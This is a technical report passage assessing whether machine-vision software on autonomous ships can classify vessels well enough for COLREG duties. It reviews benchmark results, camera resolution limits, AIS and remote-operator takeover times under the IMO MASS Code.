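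The software was first by an average of 24 seconds (30 seconds for ships and 11 seconds for buoys). In the crossing example, turning 24 seconds earlier would add about 65 metres to the passing distance. The lead varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 41 seconds. If the differences followed the normal curve the researchers fitted, the navigator was first for more than a quarter of the objects.

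This is good evidence that software can pick out objects early in daylight, but little evidence on whether software or people recognise them better. The software had only two labels, "ship" and "buoy", so it did not have to tell a yacht from a motorboat. A navigator can look at an object without identifying it. The navigator may also have already known about a ship from the radar, and the eye-tracking glasses could not show which objects on the screens caught the navigator's attention. Blanke and colleagues do not give the number of navigators, and they limited the eye-tracking to daylight.

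A lookout who glances at an object late may have had good reason to look elsewhere first. Software can examine a whole image at once, but a person has to choose where to look, and experience helps with this. On the ferry between Elsinore and Helsingborg, one navigator kept watching a headland with no ship in view, because large, fast ships sometimes come out from behind it. Blanke and colleagues also cite a study of 16 boat drivers at high speed, in which the experienced drivers looked further ahead and the novices looked more at nearby objects and electronic displays.

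Displays can distract professionals too. Khalique (2024) tracked watchkeepers' eyes in simulators and on ships to measure how much multifunction displays distracted them from the lookout. He argued that COLREG should define "proper lookout", because the lack of a definition may contribute to the problem.

Accident investigations show what happens when people keep a poor lookout. The *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* by the United Kingdom's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) examined collisions, near-collisions, groundings and contacts from 1994 to 2003. MAIB (2023) was still concerned that crews often circumvented the basic protections of a dedicated lookout at night and an alarm that sounds when the officer on watch stops responding.

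In the fatal collision between the cargo ships *Scot Carrier* and *Karin Høj*, neither vessel had posted a lookout. The watchkeeper on *Scot Carrier* was using a tablet computer and changed course without checking that it was safe, according to MarineLink's *Watchkeeper Distraction, No Lookouts Led to Fatal Collision*. The Maritime Executive's *Lack of Lookouts and Poor Navigation Cited in Another Accident Report* describes a less serious collision in October 2023 in which neither officer was keeping an effective lookout. The MAIB wrote more generally in its annual report of July 2025 that "humans do not make good monitors", as quoted in Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*.

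In these two collisions, people mainly failed to look properly, rather than mistaking one type of vessel for another. Software has an advantage here because it does not get bored, drink or watch videos. But investigators see the watches that went wrong, not the far larger number in which an officer identified a yacht and kept clear. Their cases therefore cannot be used to calculate an error rate per encounter, and a study of accidents caused by poor watchkeeping cannot show how common it is.

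To compare an autonomous ship with a competently run crewed ship, an Administration needs to know how often an attentive officer misidentifies a vessel, and at what distance. Neither the Danish comparison nor these investigations provide that figure, and it would be a mistake to assume it is close to zero.

### Should regulators set numbers?

Chapter 16 of the MASS Code, which covers navigation, requires compliance with COLREG. The navigation system should also "maintain adequate situational awareness for the purpose of ensuring safe navigation". It should continuously monitor the information it needs within the ship's operational envelope, analyse the situation and predict how it will develop. The IMO's definition of situational awareness includes understanding the meaning of what the system perceives, which clearly covers object classification. But the chapter sets no detection range, list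 of classes or maximum error rate, so the Administration has to decide what is adequate.

COLREG is much more exact about sending signals than about receiving them, because its drafters could assume human eyes and ears. A light with a range of 6 nautical miles must have an intensity of 94 candelas, and the whistle of a ship 200 metres or longer must produce 143 decibels at one metre.

Classification societies have gone a little further. Margat and Stadermann quote DNV rules that require an autonomous ship to be able to recognise all the lights, shapes and sound signals in COLREG, and to detect ships, buoys and lighthouses in any direction while it pitches and rolls. The quoted rules amount to a list of classes, with no range or error rate. Bureau Veritas says sensors should detect a life raft or a person in the water at up to several hundred metres. A ship at 12 knots covers 300 metres in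 about 50 seconds and 500 metres in about 80, so it may have time to turn away but probably not to stop.

The main argument for numbers is consistency. Without them, two Administrations could accept very different lookouts as "adequate", and a designer would not know what to build until late in the approval process. A test in which the ship missed 12 yachts out of 100 is also much harder to dispute than an expert's opinion that its awareness was inadequate.

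There are also substantial objections to a fixed specification. The Code is meant to be goal-based and technology-neutral, and a fixed specification could favour today's cameras over something better. Developers might train their software to pass the test rather than to cope with real traffic. A single range would also suit some ships badly. If the lookout needs to identify a yacht 10 minutes before a collision, the required range is the closing speed multiplied by 10 minutes, which is 2.2 nautical miles for the 12-knot ship in the example and 3.4 for a ship at 20 knots.

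This objection is a reason to set the time rather than the distance, and to let each applicant calculate the range from the ship's speed and turning ability. At night, no lookout could meet the 10-minute requirement for a yacht whose lights are visible at only 1 nautical mile. The rule would therefore also have to cover what the ship does about a radar echo it cannot identify, such as slowing down or keeping well clear.

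Each kind of mistake should have its own maximum error rate, with the strictest limits on missed objects and on mistakes that reverse the duty to give way. Setting these limits requires agreement on what the labels mean. Blanke and colleagues called for a standard vocabulary for objects at sea and public databases of labelled images, so that authorities could assess software independently.

Testing would be manageable, because about 300 correct identifications in a row would show with 95% confidence that a lookout mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 sailing vessels for motorboats. The arithmetic is the same as for accident-free ship-years. The encounters would have to be independent and typical of the ship's route, with separate sets for day, night and poor visibility. Experienced officers could be tested on the same encounters, with binoculars and radar, to give the Administration a human error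 rate to compare with the machine's.

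## How well machines classify objects at sea

The newest published tests of maritime vision software mostly measure whether it detects a vessel. Few measure whether it can distinguish the vessel types in Rule 18, and the scores are seldom reported with the distance to the vessel. These gaps exist partly because of how classifiers work and partly because a camera records very little detail of a distant boat.

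### From an image to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A neural network turns this grid into a label through many layers of arithmetic. The first layers pick out edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a tall triangle above a hull. Developers train the network on thousands of images that people have labelled, rather than writing a rule for what a sail looks like. They compare its output with the labels and adjust the numbers inside it until the errors shrink.

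The last layer gives each class a raw score $z$. A common way to turn the scores into percentages is the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the scores for a small craft are 2 for motorboat, 1 for sailing vessel and −1 for buoy. The function converts these to about 71%, 26% and 4%, so the label is "motorboat" with a confidence score of 71%. The 26% for sailing vessel is above the 10% threshold from the earlier example, so the ship should give way despite the label.

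Softmax percentages always add up to 100%, so a network with these three classes will divide 100% among them even when the object is a drifting container. Many detectors instead score each class separately, so every score can be low. Low scores better reflect that an object is unfamiliar, but the software usually discards anything below a set score, so the container may not appear in the output.

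### Precision, recall and calibration

Take 100 small craft, of which 20 are under sail and 80 under engine, and suppose the software labels them as follows.

| | Labelled "sailing vessel" | Labelled "motorboat" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 craft under sail | 15 | 5 |
| 80 craft under engine | 3 | 77 |

The software classifies 92 of the 100 correctly. *Precision* is the share of its "sailing vessel" labels that are correct, 15 out of 18, or 83%. *Recall* is the share of the real sailing vessels that it labels as such, 15 out of 20, or 75%. Recall matters more for a cargo ship, because the ship may fail to give way to the five yachts the software missed (top right). Software that labelled everything a motorboat would be right 80% of the time, but its recall for sailing vessels would be zero.

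A developer can raise recall by accepting "sailing vessel" at a lower score, but more motorboats will then get the label and precision will fall. Most benchmarks avoid judging software at one arbitrary setting by using average precision (AP), which combines precision at every level of recall into one number.

*Calibration* is how closely the software's confidence scores match how often it is right. In the table, the software labels 82 craft "motorboat" and is wrong about 5 of them, so a well-calibrated classifier would give these labels an average confidence of about 94%. If the average is 98%, the classifier is overconfident, and a ship that relies on its scores will stand on too often.

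Developers can often correct this by dividing every raw score by a constant fitted on a separate set of images. Dividing the scores in the first example by 2 gives 55% motorboat, 33% sailing vessel and 12% buoy. The label and the accuracy stay the same, but the percentages become more useful for deciding what to do. A constant fitted on images from clear summer days may be wrong in drizzle. None of the benchmark scores below measures calibration, although the decision to give way or stand on depends heavily on it.

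### How distance limits a camera

A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has 32 pixels per degree. An object of width $L$ at distance $d$ covers an angle of about $57.3 \times L/d$ degrees, so its width in the image is

$$32 \times 57.3 \times \frac{L}{d}$$

pixels. The table gives the result for things a lookout may need to see.

| Object | ½ nautical mile | 1 nautical mile | 2 nautical miles |
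|---|---|---|---|
| 10-metre boat, broadside | 20 pixels | 10 | 5 |
| The same boat, bow-on (3 metres wide) | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Gap between two lights, one 2 metres above the other | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ball or cone, 0.6 metres | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

At half a nautical mile the ball is a single dark pixel. No amount of training will let a classifier tell a ball from a cone using one pixel, because the image does not contain the difference. At 2 nautical miles, the boat's five pixels may be enough to show that it is taller than it is long, and therefore perhaps a yacht, but hardly enough to show whether it is also using its engine.

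Benchmarks usually call an object small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. A yacht ten metres long and about as high stays below that size until it is roughly 570 metres away. In the crossing example, where the two vessels close at 13 knots, the yacht comes within that distance less than a minute and a half before the collision.

A zoom lens with tenfold magnification gives the boat 50 pixels at 2 nautical miles, but narrows the view to 6 degrees, so the camera would need 60 separate views to cover the whole horizon. The ship therefore needs radar or a wide-angle camera to direct the zoom camera, which will not be pointed at an object that neither has detected. Thermal cameras have lower resolution, typically 640 by 512 pixels according to Liu and colleagues, which leaves the boat less than 2 pixels wide in the same 60-degree view.

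Some systems lose detail by shrinking camera images before analysing them. Pashenko, Pipchenko and Shevchenko, in *Designing a YOLOv8n-based Video Surveillance System for Ship Aspect Recognition*, chose a small network that runs most efficiently on images up to 640 by 640 pixels. They preferred zoom cameras to wide-angle ones, because shrinking a wide-angle image removes the detail of distant vessels. When Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *WUTDet*, gave one network images of 1,333 by 800 pixels instead of 640 by 640, its AP for small ships rose from 3.7 to 34.5 out of 100. Its speed fell from about 8 images per second to 3, which is probably still fast enough for a cargo ship. Pashenko and colleagues calculated a minimum of about one image per second in ideal conditions, though they recommend 15 to 30 to cope with waves and manoeuvres.

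### What the newest tests found

Liang and colleagues built the largest of the recent collections, with about 100,000 images and 381,000 labelled ships. A 35-metre port supply vessel recorded the images over three months in the waters around Zhoushan, China. They then trained and tested 20 detection networks.

The other main source is a yearly competition in which teams run their software on images whose correct answers are withheld. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. In one track, the software has to outline every object in images from LaRS, a collection of scenes from the viewpoint of small uncrewed boats.

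| Task | Source | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a box around every ship in ordinary camera images | Liang and colleagues | AP 71.8 (56.7 for small ships, 88.4 for large) |
| Put a box around vessels and navigational objects in thermal images | Kiefer and colleagues | AP 48.7 |
| Outline and name eight kinds of moving or floating obstacle (LaRS) | Kiefer and colleagues | 43.0 out of 100 |
| Find obstacles with a small onboard computer, at 30 images per second or more | Kiefer and colleagues | Precision 63%, recall 70% (this year's winner) |
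| Find visible buoys and match them to the chart | Kiefer and colleagues | Precision 92%, recall 69% (overall winner) |

For every 100 obstacles, the software on the onboard computer found about 70 and reported about 42 that were not there. On this evidence, it would be a poor sole lookout. The buoy result is better in that a match to the chart was nearly always right, but the winning software missed 31 of every 100 visible buoys.

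AP depends on how closely each box fits its object as well as on whether the software detects the object, so a score of 48.7 does not mean that it missed half of them. Fit is measured as the area where the software's box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. If a box is one pixel too far to the left, the result is 0.67 for a box 5 pixels square and 0.96 for one 50 pixels square. AP averages the scores at ten required levels of overlap, from 0.50 to 0.95, so errors that make little difference to a ship greatly lower the score for small objects. On the thermal track, the best score was 82.7 when the required overlap was only 0.50.

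Processing speed is less of an obstacle than the winning entry suggests. That entry combined six networks and took two to three minutes per image, during which a ship at 12 knots covers about half a nautical mile. The third-place team scored 46.9 with software that processed 1.5 images per second on a desktop graphics card.

Small objects account for most of the difficulty. In the thermal images, 63% of the objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and the typical navigational object was about 8 pixels wide and 19 high. The smallest obstacles in LaRS were the most numerous, and software missed them most often. Progress on these tracks was also slow. No LaRS entry beat the best existing method, and the winner of the onboard-computer track scored slightly below the previous year's winner.

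### Rain, glare and darkness

Liang and colleagues' best network had an AP of 71.9 in normal conditions, 72.9 in fog and in low light, 70.7 in glare and 65.5 in rain.

A likely explanation for the higher score in fog is that people marked the ships by looking at the images, so a ship completely hidden by fog is not among the correct answers, and the software is not marked down for missing it. The team also discarded badly blurred images. The fog score therefore measures how well software finds ships that a person could still see in the picture, not the risk of colliding with a ship that nobody could see.

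The effect of haze on an image follows a simple law. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, the camera records

$$g = f\,t + A(1 - t)$$

where $f$ is the clear image, $A$ is the brightness of the haze and $t$ is the share of light that gets through. That share falls exponentially with distance. If visibility is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, an object at half that distance keeps about 22%. With a visibility of 4 nautical miles, which few sailors would call fog, the five pixels of the boat at 2 nautical miles have already lost more than three quarters of their contrast. Developers use such formulas to add artificial haze, rain and darkness to clear training images, because real ones are scarce.

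These formulas describe the air between the camera and the boat. Salt or water on the lens is a different problem because it spoils the same part of every image until the lens is cleaned. Liang and colleagues removed severely blurred images, so their scores can't be used to predict how a network performs behind a dirty lens.

Scores in the MaCVi results fell most in darkness. One track combined ordinary cameras, thermal cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The winning software's outlines of moving obstacles overlapped the correct ones by 79% by day and 35% at night. The second-placed team fell from 70% to 7%. Part of the drop may come from the design of the contest, since the labelled images were all taken by day and the night images were hidden from the teams. But ships also meet conditions for which their developers had no labelled images, and the thermal cameras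 and lidar did not prevent the drop.

### What a vessel is doing

Liang and colleagues labelled every vessel "ship". They argue that many of the vessels in their images are too small for people to label reliably by type. This is a sound reason, and it means that the problem is partly in the images rather than in the networks. They also argue that a ship's type is not critical for decisions on avoiding collisions. That is true for predicting how close two vessels will pass, but not for deciding which must keep clear, at least for the types in Rule 18.

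Other collections have more labels, but rarely the right ones. LaRS puts boats and ships in one class and separates them from rowing boats, swimmers and paddle boards. *MVTD* (2025), a set of 182 video sequences for testing vessel-tracking software, has four classes: boat, ship, sailboat and uncrewed vessel. The Singapore Maritime Dataset of 2017 has ten. The MODS and MaSTr1325 benchmarks, which *Real-Time Fusion of Visual and Chart Data for Enhanced Maritime Vision* (2025) cites as contributions to obstacle detection, are also mainly about finding obstacles.

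Image datasets with detailed vessel types tend to contain close-ups. According to the comparison by Liang and colleagues, MVDD13 has 13 categories, but 95% of its objects appear large and fewer than 1% appear small. In the available part of SeaShips, which has six categories of inland vessel, 91% appear large. A high score on either dataset therefore doesn't show that software can recognise objects at the distance where a ship has to decide what to do.

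Even a perfect hull classifier could not determine a ship's duties towards a trawler, because these depend on whether the trawler is fishing and its hull is the same either way. Software could look for the two cones, gear over the side, or slow and steady movement. But the cones are too small for a wide-angle camera, the gear may be under water, and a track of the trawler's movement takes time to build up.

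A ship's lights at night reveal more about its activity than its hull does by day. *Research on Methods for the Recognition of Ship Lights* (2025), from Dalian Maritime University, describes a method that covers 36 types of vessel. The software finds the lights and their colours, describes their number and arrangement with 23 measures, determines whether the bow, stern or a side is visible, and then identifies the type. The university's researchers report high accuracy. They note that little earlier work has been done on identifying types from lights, and that one previous method covered only a few types, such as container ships and passenger ships, which is too few for collision avoidance.

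This is much closer to what COLREG requires than a label such as "boat", but a method with several steps can fail at the first step. A trawler that is under way and fishing, seen from its port side, shows green over white and a red sidelight. If software detects each light 90% of the time, independently, it detects all three 73% of the time. If it misses the green light, the remaining white above red looks like an ordinary small vessel under engine seen from that side. At 2 nautical miles, two lights 2 metres apart are one pixel apart in the image from the camera described above, so they may well merge.

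Researchers have studied the lights of buoys less than they have studied ships. *Multilabel Video Classification Model of Navigation Mark's Lights Based on Deep Learning*, an earlier study, noted that little research had covered navigational marks. Its model classifies video rather than single images, which suits lights that flash in a pattern.

A lookout must also judge which way a vessel is pointing. Pashenko and colleagues trained their network to recognise eight views of a ship, such as the bow, the stern and the port side. In the last stage of training it reached a precision of 70% and a recall of 61%. The dataset had only 1,742 images, and they could not enlarge it by mirroring, a common method, because a mirror image turns a port side into a starboard side. The network also mistook parts of the background for ships until they added images without ships. Their cameras are designed to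 cover 6 nautical miles, but the scores come from a general collection of images, not from ships at that distance.

Adding more labels does little to solve the problem of rare objects, because nobody can list everything that floats. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a single-camera proof of concept that uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images together with text. Conventional software finds the open water and proposes safe manoeuvres, and the model chooses among them based on the meaning of the scene rather than on fixed categories alone. In principle, such a model could infer from a moored boat and a flag that a diver may be in the water, even if "diver" is not on any list. A proof of concept does not establish how often the model would do this, or how often it would wrongly infer that a diver is present.

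All five MaCVi tracks are about images and other spatial data, and none tests whether software can recognise a fog signal or judge where it came from.

### What AIS adds

Besides using cameras, a ship can learn another vessel's type from its AIS messages, which are as easy to read in darkness as in daylight and at any distance within radio range. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021) report in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* that AIS is mandatory for ships above 300 tonnes on international voyages, all cargo ships above 500 tonnes and all passenger ships. They recommend that collision-avoidance software use AIS without depending on it.

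The type is a two-digit code. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator for training navigation software, sorts vessels by the first digit, which puts fishing, towing, dredging, diving, military and sailing vessels in one class. That may be adequate for a simulator that mainly steers cargo ships and tankers through an anchorage. On a real ship, this grouping would merge vessels that Rule 18 ranks differently. The full code separates them but still describes the vessel, not what it is doing.

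AIS has another field, navigational status, with values such as "engaged in fishing", "under way sailing" and "not under command". It is the closest thing to a direct answer to the lookout's question, but someone on board has to set it and change it each time the vessel starts or stops fishing. The simpler transponders that many yachts carry do not transmit it.

*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) notes that ships often combine AIS with other sensors because AIS signals can be missing or false. Crews enter the vessel type by hand, and *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised uncrewed boats, describes these entries as unreliable in practice. AIS also has gaps where cameras do, since it is most dependable for large merchant ships, which are the easiest to see, and least dependable for small sailing and fishing boats.

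AIS is still valuable when a small craft does transmit its status. Suppose the camera gives a 26% chance that a yacht is under sail, and AIS reports "under way sailing". If 70% of yachts under sail send that status, and 5% of those under engine still send it because someone forgot to change it, a yacht under sail is 14 times as likely to send it as one under engine. The report then raises the odds that the yacht is under sail from 0.35 to 4.9, and the probability from 26% to 83%. The 70% and 5% are invented, and a designer would need real figures for the ship's own waters.

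It seems prudent to let AIS add a reason to give way but not remove one. If the camera detects a sail and AIS reports a motorboat, the ship should still keep clear. But anyone who can transmit a false AIS message could then make the ship turn, so the software should at least check that radar shows a vessel at the reported position.

### Is the technology immature?

Many people who call object classification immature are making a general judgement rather than reporting a test of it. Larsen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that detecting, classifying and tracking objects might be challenging in some weather, and that the solutions proposed at the time relied on major simplifications. They wrote this as background to a study of collision avoidance, which simulated a supply ship on a calm sea. In *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping* (2024), Lützhöft and Earthy describe how early enthusiasm for uncrewed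 ships gave way to a more measured view as experience revealed limitations and risks. They drew on workshops and conversations with people in the industry, and wrote about autonomous shipping as a whole.

Researchers who have run tests name more specific problems. In 2026 Kiefer and colleagues called small objects the central difficulty in thermal images, and concluded that combining sensors remains difficult when some are degraded. Liang and colleagues compared 20 networks and concluded that detection in crowded, complicated scenes still needs to improve. Liu and colleagues, also in 2026, listed three open problems: small objects, severely degraded images, and handling uncertainty when combining sensors.

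These tests are strong evidence that software does not yet reliably find small and distant craft. They are weaker evidence about classification in the sense of Rule 18, because hardly any of them included the relevant vessel types. Classification can be called "immature" mainly because few people have tested software on those types, and less because software has failed such tests. A developer may have better unpublished results, but an Administration has no reason to assume so until it has seen them.

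Machines have advantages over human lookouts. Software doesn't get tired, it can watch every direction at once, and in the Danish ferry trial it noticed objects earlier on average than the navigators did. *When appearance and motion disagree* notes that human lookouts in a busy waterway cannot attend to every vessel. The best network of Liang and colleagues reached an average precision (AP) of 88.4 on large ships.

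The Maritime Executive's *NYK Tests AI System to Automatically Identify Navigation Hazards* describes a trial in which the Japanese shipping company NYK installed a recognition system by the Israeli firm Orca AI on one of its vessels. NYK wanted to check how well the system detects objects and how much it helps the lookout, and to improve it with data from the voyage. Because these are a customer's aims rather than a measured comparison with officers, they should carry little weight with an assessor.

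Comparing software with a perfect officer would also be unfair. In *Identify day shapes*, an assessment for future watchkeeping officers, candidates pass if they correctly identify at least 18 of 20 vessels from their shapes. Someone who is right 80% of the time would pass about one attempt in five. The test may be held in a laboratory with pictures on paper or a screen, so it mainly checks whether candidates know the signals. Software could probably pass it with clear, close pictures, but that would not show that a camera can resolve the shapes at sea.

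### Why a score is not an error rate at sea

Benchmarks test software on individual images, but an encounter at sea lasts for minutes. Suppose software misses a boat in 30% of images. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the boat in ten images in a row would be $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. But if the software misses the boat because a white hull is hard to see against breaking waves, the next nine images will probably look much the same, and the chance stays close to 30%. Software with the same benchmark score could therefore be an excellent lookout or a dangerous one, depending on how much its errors repeat from one image to the next.

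Precision also depends on the mix of vessels. In the example with 100 craft, the software correctly labelled 75% of the yachts as sailing vessels and wrongly gave that label to about 4% of the motorboats. On a winter route where only 2 craft in 100 are under sail, the same software would produce about 1.5 correct "sailing vessel" labels and 3.7 false ones per 100 craft. Its precision would drop from 83% to 29%.

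Test images also tend to resemble the training images more closely than images from a new route would. To check for this, Liang and colleagues assembled another 3,276 images from three collections, and found that networks trained on their own images performed best on them. However, one of the three collections was their own, which favoured those networks. They had also removed all images without ships from their main collection, so scores on it do not measure how often software raises a false alarm when the sea is empty, as it is for much of a cargo ship's time at sea.

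What an assessor wants to know is closer to this:

$$E = \sum_k n_k \, m_k \, c_k$$

Here $E$ is the expected number of dangerous errors per voyage. For each vessel type $k$, $n_k$ is the number the ship meets on a collision course, $m_k$ is the share for which the software still has the wrong duty when the ship needs to act, and $c_k$ is the share of those errors that nothing else corrects in time. With 20 sailing vessels, an $m$ of 5% and a $c$ of 10%, the result is 0.1, or one dangerous error in ten voyages.

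Traffic records can give a fair estimate of $n$, at least for vessels that transmit. The benchmarks give at best a rough idea of $m$, because they rarely separate the vessel types in Rule 18 and do not record whether the correct label came in time. They contain no information about $c$, which depends on the rest of the ship and on whoever supervises it.

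## Relying on remote operators

When software is wrong about another vessel, a person may still be able to correct the error before the ship has to act. In the first interim proposal, that person is a qualified remote operator in a remote operations centre (ROC) ashore. Software on board detects and tracks objects, and the operator decides what a doubtful object is or takes over the ship. In the formula for dangerous errors per voyage, a good operator lowers $c$, the share of errors that nothing else corrects in time. How far $c$ falls depends largely on what the operator is doing when the software makes an error.

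### Three ways to use a remote operator

An operator can steer the ship the whole time (*remote control*), watch it the whole time and step in when necessary (*supervision*), or do something else until the ship alerts them (*on-call operation*). Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) draw much the same distinctions in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, after reviewing 100 studies. The table shows which mistakes an operator can catch under each arrangement.

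| What the software does | Remote control | Supervision | On-call operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that it is unsure of a vessel's type | The operator identifies the vessel | The operator identifies the vessel | The operator identifies it if the call comes early enough |
| Gives a wrong label with high confidence | The operator can notice before steering | The operator notices only by checking the label against the picture | Nobody gets a call |
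| Misses an object | The operator may see it on video or radar | The operator may see it, if looking at the right screen | Nobody gets a call |
| Reports an object that is not there | The operator ignores it | The operator can cancel the turn | The operator answers a needless call, or the ship turns |

A serious weakness of on-call operation is that it only helps with mistakes the software makes with low confidence. In the earlier example of 100 craft, the software labelled five yachts as motorboats. Suppose it gave three of those labels a confidence of 55% and the other two 98%. If it calls the operator whenever its confidence is below 90%, the operator can correct the first three labels but is not alerted to the other two. Raising the threshold to 99% would alert the operator to all five, but probably also to most of the 77 motorboats that the software labelled correctly.

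To estimate $c$, let $a$ be the share of dangerous errors that reach an operator, $b$ the share of those that arrive in time, and $h$ the share of those that the operator gets right. Then

$$c = 1 - a\,b\,h$$

As an illustration, if 60% of the errors reach the operator, 80% of these arrive in time and the operator judges 90% of those correctly, $c$ is 57%. The earlier example assumed 10%, which gave one dangerous error in ten voyages. At 57%, there would be more than one in every two voyages. Getting back to 10% would take about 97% on all three measures. An excellent operator therefore cannot make up for software that seldom alerts them.

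The operator doesn't always have to take over the steering. If the software sends a close-up of a craft, the operator may be able to tell in seconds whether it is under sail. This works well for sails and day shapes but less well for fishing, because an operator may need to watch a trawler for a while to tell whether it is fishing. An operator who sees only a cropped picture could also miss a second trawler towing the other end of the net.

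### What the MASS Code requires

Under chapter 8 of the IMO's Code, the human master responsible for the ship should have the means to intervene when necessary. Remote operators should be able to interpret what the systems report, check the systems' decisions where appropriate, and override them. The Code's reason is that operating a MASS without any human interaction "has limitations". Operators should therefore always be able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task", a condition that is hard to meet when the task is avoiding a collision a few minutes away.

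For object classification, the most important condition is that operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume control. The Code does not specify how many minutes are ample, so the Administration again has to decide. The Code does specify that overriding the navigation system should be simple and take effect immediately, but that is little help to an operator who has just sat down and does not yet know which way to turn the ship.

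Under chapter 14, remote operators need training in remote operations on top of their STCW-level qualifications, and they should get to know each ship before working on it. The owner should not give them any task they cannot do safely and effectively from the ROC. This could rule out some lookout tasks. If even a well-qualified officer can't tell a ball from a cone on the ship's video, the owner should not give the ROC the task of identifying day shapes.

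Under chapter 17, the communications link should keep its capacity after any single failure. If the link degrades or drops out, the ship should take predefined measures, including entering a fallback state when necessary. Under chapter 18, only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ROC and the ship should clearly indicate which location has control. Otherwise an operator ashore and a crew member on board could each believe that the other was dealing with the yacht.

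On-call operation suits these conditions least. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design in which a small crew on board rests until the ship calls. It compares this with today's unattended engine rooms, where the duty engineer can stay in a cabin during the watch. That is a real precedent, but an engine alarm usually sounds because a temperature or pressure has passed a limit, and there is no such trigger when software confidently mislabels a yacht as a motorboat.

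The Code also calls for an "appropriate and effective" watch and for duties that keep watchkeepers attentive. An operator who is asleep or busy elsewhere is not keeping a watch in any ordinary sense. The owner would therefore have to show that the software is keeping one, which is in doubt while object classification is immature.

### A time budget for taking over

Suppose a ship is heading straight for a small, barely moving boat at 15 knots, and its software cannot determine whether the boat is drifting or has a net out. If this doubt arises 2 nautical miles from the boat, the ship will reach it in 8 minutes, but at half a nautical mile it will take only 2. Getting the operator's attention and turning the ship each take up part of that time.

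| Step | Remote control | Supervision | On-call operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software or operator notices the doubtful object | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Link and display delay | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Operator gets to the console if necessary and understands the situation | 10 | 40 | 190 |
| Operator identifies the boat and decides | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ship turns 30 degrees | 30 | 30 | 30 |
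| Total | 1½ minutes | 2 minutes | 4½ minutes |

Most of these figures are assumptions, and a large loaded ship may turn more slowly. There is some evidence, though, for how long an operator needs to understand the situation. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies that suggest around 20 seconds or more for someone already in the control room. For people who have to get there first, they surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge. The masters said they took about 3 minutes to arrive and understand an emergency well enough to make decisions.

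Once the ship has turned 30 degrees, it will pass the boat at half the distance that then remains between them. At 15 knots the ship covers 463 metres a minute, so each minute left after the turn adds about 230 metres to the passing distance.

| Doubt arises at | Time available | Passing distance, remote control | Passing distance, supervision | Passing distance, on-call operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
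| 2 nautical miles | 8 minutes | 1,500 metres | 1,400 metres | 800 metres |
| 1 nautical mile | 4 minutes | 580 metres | 460 metres | Too late |
| ½ nautical mile | 2 minutes | 120 metres | Too late | Too late |

At 2 nautical miles, all three arrangements work. At 1 nautical mile, the ship reaches the boat just as the on-call operator decides what to do, which leaves no time to turn. At half a nautical mile, even an operator who is already steering leaves only 120 metres of clearance, which may not be enough to avoid the net, since fishing gear can extend more than 150 metres.

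Calling the operator earlier would help, but in the camera image from the previous chapter a ten-metre boat at 2 nautical miles is only about 5 pixels wide. Nearly every small craft is hard to identify at that range, so on a summer afternoon the operator might get dozens of calls about yachts that would have become easy to identify a few minutes later. The operator also has only the same 5 pixels to work from, and so needs a zoom camera as much as the software does.

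Slowing down is an easier way to gain time. Halving the ship's speed to 7.5 knots doubles the time it takes to reach a stationary boat, ignoring the time it takes to slow down. Slowing down works less well when the ship may have a duty to stand on, because the other skipper expects it to keep its speed.

In the survey, masters of conventional ships took an average of 3.2 minutes to take charge in their most recent emergency call to the bridge and had 10.3 minutes available. In their most stressful call, they took 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. Experience made no measurable difference to how quickly they said they could respond. A few reported needing up to 10 minutes in an emergency, during which a ship at 15 knots covers 2.5 nautical miles. The masters recalled these times from memory, and the times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator sitting at a console does not have to make.

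The master of a conventional ship is also on call, but this is a weaker precedent for relying on a remote operator than it may seem. The officer who calls the master is a qualified watchkeeper who keeps looking, can turn the ship before the master arrives, and can explain what is wrong. In the most stressful cases, the masters rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37, but the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment as effective in only 18 and ineffective in 11. A remote operator who takes over from software has only the messages and alarms to go on, at least at first.

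### What takeover experiments found

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people, some navigators and some gamers, in a simulator. Each participant intervened twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, much as software might when it reports that it is uncertain about a vessel's class. The second time, the participant had to detect the event and take over unprompted, much as an operator would have to when software misclassifies a vessel without reporting any uncertainty.

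The researchers also varied how long participants monitored the ships beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), how many ships they supervised (one or three), how long they had to act (20 or 60 seconds), and whether they had a decision support system. Participants performed worse with three ships, with less time to act, and without decision support. The navigators and gamers performed similarly.

The experiment had five factors with two options each, including the participants' backgrounds, which makes 32 combinations, as many as there were participants. The results can therefore show the average effect of each factor, but they provide little evidence about any particular combination, such as three ships and 20 seconds without support. The tie between navigators and gamers is also a poor reason to drop the Code's requirement for STCW qualifications. Reacting well to a critical event within a minute is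 only part of a watchkeeper's job, and someone can do it without knowing that three red lights in a vertical line indicate a vessel constrained by her draught.

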